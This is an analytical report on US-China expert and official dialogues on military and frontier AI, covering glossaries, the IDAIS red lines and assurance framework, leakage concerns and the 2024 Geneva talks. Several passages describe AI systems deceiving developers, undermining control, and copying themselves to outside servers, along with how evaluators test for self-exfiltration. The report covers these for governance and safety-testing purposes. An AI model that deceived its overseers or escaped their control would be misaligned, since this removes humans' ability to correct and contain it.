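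The term "autonomous weapons systems" shows why the work was necessary. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American team used the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that a human supervisor can override.

The Chinese team, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), quoted a paper that its government had submitted to UN talks in 2022. The Chinese government divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

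- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that humans cannot predict.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can intervene at any time.

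Suppose a drone searches an area, identifies a tank and attacks it unless its operator calls it off. This drone is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition but "acceptable" under China's, because the operator can stop it. The same drone without a radio link isn't "acceptable", because nobody can call it off. But it isn't "unacceptable" either if it attacks only tanks or does not learn, because a weapon must have all five characteristics to be in that category. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also reads the list as requiring all five, and argues that it lets Beijing defend humanitarian principles while leaving room for supervised autonomous weapons. If the governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" and each applied its own definition, the United States would give up both drones and China would give up neither.

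The definitions of "unmanned system" are much closer. Both teams use nearly the same words to describe an electro-mechanical system that performs missions with no human operator aboard. But the American definition excludes missiles and artillery, while the Chinese one doesn't mention them. An agreement to report deployments of unmanned systems could therefore lead to a dispute over whether it covers cruise missiles. The American team noted that the Pentagon's own dictionary classes a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

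Brookings says the teams compared what their governments had published rather than settle for the "lowest common denominator" in a single definition of each term. A merged definition of autonomous weapons would have had to be so vague that it could be read as covering both drones or neither, which would have hidden the disagreement that officials most needed to know about. The experts also had no authority to change official definitions. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher in the working group, said the point was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

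The disadvantage is that readers can easily mistake two separate lists for an agreement. Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", and Forrest called the result a common glossary. The published lists show that the teams agreed on which terms to define, but often not on what those terms meant.

The second stage dealt with the risks of AI. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans called a risk catastrophic if the event would do permanent harm to a fifth or more of a country's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. For an existential risk they used the same proportions for the whole world. This is unusual, since writers on AI generally reserve "existential" for extinction or something close to it. The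 Americans also defined strategic stability, a term that had caused trouble in the nuclear dialogue, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force against the other.

### Uneven progress

By 2025 the agenda had moved beyond weapons. At the twelfth round, in Munich, Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired a session on ranking AI risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). In Dubai that November, participants acted out scenarios about non-state groups armed with AI and about AI systems that behave inconsistently. At the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 people discussed loss of control and the effects of AI on nuclear and biological security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026).

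The participants are fairly modest about what the talks achieved. At the public session in January 2025, Xiao said the project had met its original aims of building communication and trust among the experts, but that tension between the countries had limited its progress. New sanctions made the talks harder. Schneider complained that the United States had published its policies on military AI and China had not yet done the same. China had submitted its position on autonomous weapons to the UN, but outsiders can learn little from that negotiating paper about how the Chinese military uses AI.

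Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, gave a similar account in Geneva in the summer of 2026. He told Brookings' podcast that progress had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. Edelman, the former White House official, said the dialogue rested on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Neither man said which meetings had failed or what had restarted progress, so it is hard to tell whether the teams' methods or political conditions led to the improvements.

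The two teams' priorities are easier to compare in a joint publication, Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which Kahl and two Chinese participants contributed replies. Melanie Sisson, of the American team, proposed ways to decide which kinds of AI-related military crisis governments should try to prevent first. Kahl pointed out that any agreement would be difficult to check. Software with military uses can sit in civilian networks, and from the outside a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspectors would need access that might reveal military secrets. Kahl therefore suggested several measures that the two governments could take without intrusive inspections:

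- telling each other in advance about exercises with AI-enabled forces
- requiring a human to approve any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime
- agreeing on ways to confirm that messages on official channels are not AI fakes
- promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems

Xiao's reply was mostly about the political relationship, including American export controls. Xiao concluded that the only way to make progress was to rebuild basic trust. Chinese experts had told Americans something similar in the nuclear talks. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, had views closer to Kahl's. Sun wanted records of AI errors, advance notice of deployments, and strict human control of nuclear command, but thought that some intelligence and logistics systems could eventually run without constant supervision.

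### Whom the Chinese participants speak for

Critics of such talks doubt that the Chinese participants are independent or influential. The Hoover Institution reports that Chinese think tanks and universities must get the central government to approve the topics and foreign guests before they can host a dialogue. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that Chinese academics' ties to the state are often hidden, and that their opinions vary less than those of Western participants. If the critics are right, Americans who travel to Munich for the talks may be hearing positions that are already public, from people who cannot change them.

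There is some evidence for this. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons is largely a long quotation from the government's paper, including its argument that a general ban could undermine countries' legitimate defence. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advised the governments to build on principles they already shared "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". Beijing had taken a similar position on nuclear weapons for years.

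But the participants also showed signs of independent thought. In the joint publication, Sun wrote that humans who supposedly control military AI systems often give only formal or symbolic approval, which is awkward for any military that promises human control. Lu told the January 2025 audience that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human mental abilities, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe they will. None of the three criticised a specific Chinese policy.

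Defenders of the talks reply that the Chinese participants are worth meeting because they are close to the government. One American in separate talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that someone was surely collecting information for the Chinese side at every meeting. The American didn't mind, because an intelligence report would carry the group's ideas to the government faster. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the Chinese team's military connections are public. Its glossary group included two serving academics from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army, and two retired senior colonels who had worked at another military university.

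The team could probably get a message to the military and, through Fu, to the foreign ministry, but it is unclear whether anyone acted on such messages. In the nuclear talks, Chinese experts with similar connections supported official negotiations, and their leaders still refused. The government's 2022 paper used two categories of weapons instead of the five-level scale. It also recommended different rules for different degrees of autonomy, but that idea is too common to trace to the dialogue. In their public accounts, the organisers name no Chinese decision that followed from the talks except the nuclear principle. There is therefore good evidence that the Chinese participants had access and could express some views of their own, but weak evidence that they influenced policy.

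Another criticism of Track 2 talks on AI, published in China-US Focus, is that most participants come from foreign policy or the military and too few understand the technology. This became less true of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue over time. In 2025, an Anthropic executive and the US Air Force's former chief of AI testing both chaired sessions.

### Other talks on military AI

The series that met in Thailand in May 2024 had begun discussing AI around 2018, slightly before the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began. By about 2020 its members were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organisation, also produced a draft code for military AI after two years of consultations with Chinese, American and other experts. The two codes may well be from the same project.

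In Thailand the Americans hoped to finalise standards for testing military AI. That December, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed a paper on the subject, probably as a result of this effort. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises its 22 recommended practices. The paper recommends that militaries test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which they will use it, look for new hazards before moving it to a different setting, and identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems. The experts also wanted governments to consider common standards for investigating serious incidents, a problem that had come up in the Thailand group's exercise about a dead pilot.

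A third group, run by China's Grandview Institute and the British mediation organisation Inter Mediate, discusses nuclear strategy, including AI's effects on nuclear security. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports the talks, reports that the experts generally favoured continued communication between the two countries.

Unlike the Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries, the testing paper gives governments a single text they could adopt. But its authors agreed partly by leaving difficult choices to governments. They did not settle how reliable a weapon must be before a military may use it, and they asked states only to "consider" which of the practices could become binding.

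## Scientists' and companies' talks on advanced AI, from 2022

In May 2024, the group in Thailand was finishing its testing standards for military AI and already planning to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next. A former senior US official in the group told DefenseScoop that advances in the technology had led them to choose the subject. AI models can analyse proteins and chemical compounds and propose new ones, and the official worried that a terrorist might combine such a tool with a language model like ChatGPT. A commercial product could create this danger regardless of what the two militaries did. Company researchers and university scientists understood such products best, but few of them attended talks on military AI.

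Talks on frontier AI began in 2023 but were still rare a year later. The best count is in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that had first surveyed unofficial talks in August 2023. Concordia found eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI, and only two of them dealt mainly with frontier AI. By comparison, China and the United States alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

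Concordia apparently counted each series of meetings as one dialogue. Its definition of frontier AI also included specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Concordia found relatively few scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity in the eight dialogues. The count dates from May 2024, so it doesn't cover later changes, such as the Brookings-Tsinghua group's shift in focus towards loss of control.

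### The company talks in Geneva

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that AI companies had been meeting Chinese experts in private. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that mostly works on conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend either.

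The participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage spending on safety research. One told the *Financial Times* that international safety standards were impossible unless this group agreed on them, and that others would then be easier to persuade. That seems too optimistic, because the group included none of the large Chinese developers, and a Tsinghua professor cannot commit Baidu to a standard.

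A negotiator who was present said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. The governments did not stop the talks. The press accounts mention no joint text or agreement. A few weeks after the second meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, which opened in Geneva the following May. The company talks may have helped prepare for this, but the timing fits the Brookings-Tsinghua and Thailand talks equally well.

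### Scientists agree on red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are easier to study because participants publish signed statements. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the organisers as Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Ditchley Foundation in Britain and FAR.AI itself, a non-profit that does safety research. The Safe AI Forum has run the later meetings. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from companies that develop AI. Its co-founder Fynn Heide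 also helped to write the guide for organisers by Guest and colleagues.

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund safety research in the same proportion.

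The signatories called for red lines without saying what these should be. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories did not explain how anyone could do this once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights.

They filled in the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10-11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories described as an incomplete list:

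- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
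- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the last one, because a developer who wants to know whether a model can copy itself has to test it, and the test is worthless if the model can hide its ability. The line on power is much harder to apply, because someone has to decide how much influence is "undue". The cyberattack line is clearer but very strict, since it rules out the ability to attack even if the system never uses it. Two years later, IDAIS scientists reported that some frontier models could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. Some of those models were already in use and had probably crossed the line.

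The signatories wanted developers to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would adopt matching rules, which an international audit would check. A country that failed could lose access to foreign markets. The proposal was ambitious at a time when Washington was already blocking sales of advanced chips to China.

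About two dozen people signed in Beijing, more than half of them Chinese. They included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research, and Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Nobody from a leading Western developer signed. The Geneva talks, by contrast, had included Western companies but no Chinese ones.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which excerpts press coverage of the meeting, presents the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit endorsement. Both descriptions may be right, but FAR.AI was reporting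 on its own project and did not name the officials or mention any commitment.

### The Venice assurance framework

The third meeting, in Venice on 5-8 September 2024, was the first with signatories from leading developers in both countries: Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and an executive of Singapore's media and communications authority also signed. The Berggruen Institute, one of the funders of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, hosted the meeting.

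The main proposal in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) was a "safety assurance framework", which would let governments act before a model crossed a red line. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Experts and governments set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line.
2. Developers test their models regularly. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
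3. For a model above a threshold, the developer writes a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A government could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.
5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model. Automatic checks confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone uses it outside the conditions that the case covers.

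For the red line on self-copying, an early warning might be a model that, in a simulated test, rents a server and transfers some of its files but cannot finish copying itself. The developer would then have to show why the finished product could not copy itself either, perhaps because it has no access to its own weights. If a customer later gave the model wider network access, that assumption would no longer hold and the model should shut down.

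The signatories also wanted an international body where national AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. They asked for money to develop ways for one country to check another's safety claims without learning its secrets.

Two versions of the text are in circulation. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, includes one in which the research funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. The version under IDAIS's name has only "a significant fraction". Gardels may have printed an earlier draft, in which case the signatories removed the only figure in the text that outsiders could easily have checked.

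### From deception to cyberattacks

The Shanghai meeting, on 22-25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive their developers. The scientists said that some existing systems had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and described several cases. At earlier meetings they had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. They again called for safety evaluations and monitoring, and wanted red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections afterwards.

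IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the Shanghai signatories. Bowman signed again, as did a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two others came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Some of the academy's past leaders have become government officials, so the two signatories gave IDAIS a closer link to a ministry than most of the professors could. The scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, whom the organisers did not name.

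The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17-19 April 2026. The full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This time the scientists were mainly worried about people misusing AI. They predicted that within a year, small groups and individuals with few resources would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, and that biological misuse would follow. Loss of control appears only at the end of the statement, among wider future risks.

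The signatories no longer asked for a global regulator, a fixed share of research budgets or loss of market access as a penalty. They wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological dangers. They said governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delay before release, and write them into a "legal compact" so that companies could not drop them. Companies that defend computer networks should get early access to the most capable models, to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. For open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, the scientists suggested removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted this would only slow its spread. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

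These demands are probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists, and neither would have to admit that its own companies might lose control of their models. The scientists also named the two countries for the first time, saying both had a particular responsibility to coordinate. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), all four founders attended.

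### What governments and companies adopted

Some official policies closely resemble what the scientists asked for, but several of these policies came first. In January 2024, two months before the Beijing statement, China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross. In February a Chinese standards body told companies to be careful with models that could deceive humans or copy or modify themselves. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes this warning, which overlaps with two of the Beijing red lines. However, Concordia found no concrete measures against these dangers in the standard, which deals mostly with the content models produce. The Oxford scientists had already called for red lines in October 2023, so they could have influenced Li, but by then these ideas were common among AI researchers in both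 countries.

By the time the Oxford signatories asked for registration in October 2023, China had already been registering generative AI products since August, mainly to control their content. In September 2023, Anthropic had published a policy linking its safety measures to its models' capabilities. The scientists said in Venice that their framework built on voluntary company policies like this one, so in this case the companies influenced the scientists.

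In other cases the statements came first. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed "behavioural red lines" for AI and named the Beijing statement as an earlier version of the idea. This is a documented case of influence, but on an organisation that cannot make rules. The head of Singapore's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and the institute's research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes ways of assessing loss-of-control risk. However, its many contributors could easily have chosen that subject without IDAIS.

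In 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s, and includes Chinese participation in international forums as part of its history. IDAIS may have contributed, but so did the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which Chinese officials attended.

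The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the incident reporting that the scientists called for in Venice two years earlier. Incident reporting is a fairly obvious idea with precedents in nuclear arms control, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the scientists influenced the agreement. No government or leading developer appears to have adopted the demand to spend a third of research budgets on safety. The organisers of the meetings in China describe receptive officials but no policy that followed.

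### The leakage objection

Scientists in these talks can reveal information that diplomats usually do not have. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes two ways this could happen. Talks might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities, which the paper calls proliferation. Dual-use systems have both civilian and military, or helpful and harmful, applications. Talks might also reveal how capable a country's existing systems are, against its government's wishes.

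Even a discussion limited to safety can spread dangerous knowledge. For example, developers make models easier to control by training them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This also makes the models more useful, so a rival who learned a better method could use it to build a better weapon as well as a safer chatbot. Research into how models work internally, often done for safety reasons, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

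Participants might reveal capabilities by accident or deliberately to win trust. If one delegation talks mainly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the other may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the first side's models have become good at them. A rival could use such information to direct its own research or to find weak systems to attack. It might also act more boldly once it knew the other side's capabilities.

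Theorists disagree about whether disclosure could speed up a race to build advanced AI. In one formal model, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In a later one, it does so only if a small lead gives a developer a much better chance of winning. More information could also calm a government that had overestimated its rival.

Guest and Williams conclude that a topic is fairly safe if people can discuss it without unpublished technical details or unpublished information about capabilities. They sort the likely topics in this way:

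| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from audits and risk assessments | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers are most urgent, judged from unreleased models |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect their model weights |
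| Safety techniques | Detecting unusual behaviour; making systems less inclined to seek power | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Abilities that help a model escape human control | Offensive abilities, such as designing biological weapons |

The last row shows how the sorting works. Suppose an American researcher explains to Chinese colleagues how to test whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. The testers use prompts or extra training to bring out the ability, and simulate any harmful steps, such as sending fraudulent emails. The Chinese researchers would become better at noticing a model escaping control. Guest and Williams put this topic on the safer side because it is hard to see how China could use a model's ability to escape its own operators as a weapon against the United States. Some risk remains,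 because similar methods could help someone build more capable AI agents. Describing a test that makes sense only for very advanced models also suggests that the speaker has one.

If the test is instead for knowledge of biological weapons, a researcher who explains how to bring out the ability is also explaining how to get weapons advice from a model, which a hostile government could use directly. A country might also prefer its rival not to know how dangerous the rival's own models are, since a rival that knows can more easily plan to use them. Scientists from the two countries can therefore agree that everyone should run such tests, but should be wary of teaching each other how. The London signatories kept to this when they asked each leading country to build its own testing capacity. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* assigns tests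 for dangerous capabilities to talks between governments, and recommends that Track 2 groups discuss new approaches to safety.

These rules exclude much of what would make the talks useful. Guest and Williams accept that participants would often learn more if they could discuss unreleased models. Company researchers know the most about those models, which makes them the most valuable participants but also gives their employers the most reason to stop them from attending. The rules also don't protect participants from being spied on when they travel to a meeting, a risk the paper leaves aside.

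Heide and a colleague at the Safe AI Forum advised Guest and Williams, so the organisers of IDAIS knew the objection well. Outsiders cannot check how closely participants follow such rules in private. In Beijing the scientists described their AI safety research agendas to each other, and Guest and Williams warn that discussing which areas a country or company is investing in can reveal its capabilities. The danger was probably small, because most of the scientists were academics who publish their work anyway.

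## The first official AI talks and the nuclear statement, 2023 to 2024

Track 2 talks on AI had been running for several years when the US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on the subject in May 2024. The clearest account of officials using Track 2 talks to prepare a negotiation comes from shortly before that meeting, but it concerns military contacts rather than AI. China had cut those contacts in August 2022.

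### Terms for military contacts

Before negotiating formally, the Biden administration used Track 2 dialogues to try out terms for restoring military contacts with China, Sarah Beran of the National Security Council told NPR. On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, to restore direct military communication, according to Radio Free Asia's *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks* (2023). The countries' top generals spoke by telephone that December. A year later, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reported that defence policy talks, meetings on military safety at sea, and contacts between regional commanders had resumed.

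The experts gave the administration somewhere to test ideas that seem to have come from officials, so the experts probably did not change the government's mind. Diplomats on both sides were still in touch, so Washington did not need Track 2 to reach Beijing. Track 2 presumably let Washington hear objections before making an offer that China could refuse. Beran did not name the dialogues or describe how the Chinese participants responded. The defence policy talks were an annual event, so the negotiators may have largely restored the old arrangements, regardless of what the experts had discussed.

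### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside to begin government talks on AI, before settling what the talks would be about. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that the Chinese statement was vaguer, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported the agreement without giving a purpose for the talks.

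Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that both men accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans. Xi and Wang also seemed serious about a direct line for AI emergencies, which the governments did not agree on until September 2026. Preparations took months. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, met Wang in Beijing in April 2024, and they agreed to hold the first talks, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

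An anonymous participant in the Thailand series thought unofficial talks had put AI on the Woodside agenda, but gave no description comparable to Beran's of how an idea about AI got from such talks to a negotiator.

### The Geneva meeting

The officials met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with about nine people on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement. The American readout is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese one.

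The two sides had come to the meeting for different reasons. A senior American official told reporters beforehand that it was for exchanging views on the technical risks of advanced systems and was not meant to produce any particular result, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation wanted Washington to reverse its tightening limits on technology exports and proposed joint research projects instead.

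| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other agencies | Department of Commerce | Ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
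| Main interest | Risks of the most advanced AI systems | Export controls, joint research and development |
| Complaint in the readout | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Global rules | A "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed at Woodside |

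American writers have mostly blamed the poor result on a mismatch between the two delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account. The published lists support this only in part. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but the delegation also included officials from the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries, which handle much of China's AI policy. Both American leaders were policy officials, and the readouts don't identify the lower-ranking delegates. Neither government listed its defence ministry as taking part, so it is doubtful that the meeting "focused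 on AI military applications", as MacCarthy and Schonander write.

The choice of Yang Tao is more informative. A Chinese analyst writing in Geopolitechs pointed out that the Foreign Ministry had put its North America department in charge of the AI talks, although its arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The analyst concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks, with AI safety as a secondary aim.

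Four people who attended told The Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said this was because Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Their suspicion was understandable. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to keep China from getting the chips it needed to build such systems, and they had said before the meeting that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation.

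The Geneva meeting was of some use. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

### Was poor preparation to blame?

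Ryan Hass of Brookings called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. In his view, the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results because nobody had aligned them beforehand. Hass has prepared such meetings, including a state visit by Xi to the United States. But he was out of government by 2024 and did not explain how he knew what had happened before the meeting.

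Much the same disagreement had already come up in the unofficial talks. The analyst in Geopolitechs had joined several expert discussions on AI governance in the months before the Geneva meeting. The Americans there mostly wanted to know whether China took seriously the extreme risks of advanced models, such as helping people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese participants were more concerned with export controls and China's right to develop AI. Some also thought that China was ahead on regulation and doubted that Washington, which relied on voluntary commitments from companies, could carry out its part of any agreement.

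The people who planned the meeting probably knew about the disagreement and went ahead anyway, since American officials had ruled out both concrete results and any bargaining over their policies. The experts' reports may never have reached the planners, but this seems less likely. Better preparation could have produced a shared agenda and spared the Americans some disappointment, but it could not have given Beijing what it wanted, because Washington was unwilling to trade access to chips for Chinese promises on safety. Singer writes that the United States was right to reject this exchange in 2024.

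Some former American officials doubt that better preparation would have helped. McGuire, who had led US-China AI policy in government, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the 2026 summit, that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless Washington applied "maximum pressure" through export controls. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, told The Times that he did not believe Chinese claims to be uninterested in highly advanced AI. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates understood the American concerns and dismissed them for tactical reasons. Sullivan, however, thought they found these risks abstract because China was more interested in using AI across its economy. The delegates' behaviour in Geneva fits both explanations.

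On the Chinese side, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, came close to Hass's diagnosis more than a year and a half before he gave it. They saw three practical problems: politics had crowded out the technology, the talks tended to stall on sanctions before reaching the shared risks, and the two sides expected different results. They suggested that governments authorise Track 2 talks before each official round, to settle its aims, and afterwards, to review what the officials had said. This is a sensible way to use experts, though Sun's institute at Tsinghua runs the dialogue with Brookings and would be an obvious candidate for the job. Existing Track 2 groups could have done some of this work before Geneva, and DefenseScoop reported that one of them was meeting in Thailand that same week.

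### Why no second meeting followed

Both governments at first seemed willing to meet again. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington wanted to continue and suggested the two sides compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values. The Geopolitechs analyst expected another round, and the two countries agreed to hold one, according to a later headline from the newsletter listed in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But Biden left office in January 2025 without a second meeting.

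Sun and Zhang blamed American technology restrictions, which they said had "significantly" reduced China's willingness to seek results on AI. They thought it was unrealistic of Washington to want to keep the dialogue separate from those restrictions. Sullivan's impression was that Chinese leaders saw AI risk as a long-term matter, which would also help explain the delay. Beijing also had a reason to wait for the American election in November, since it could not know whether the next president would honour anything it negotiated with Biden.

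A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. This is roughly what happened. Sullivan told The Times that he had urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but that it took a far more laissez-faire approach to AI and didn't seem interested. In 2025 the two governments negotiated over chips instead. Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, describes a two-year freeze in official contact on AI safety, which ended when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

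The dialogue had stalled under Biden before Trump's team declined to revive it. The conflict over export controls probably explains the stall better than poor preparation does, since the two sides could have held a well-planned second meeting at any time in those eight months and did not.

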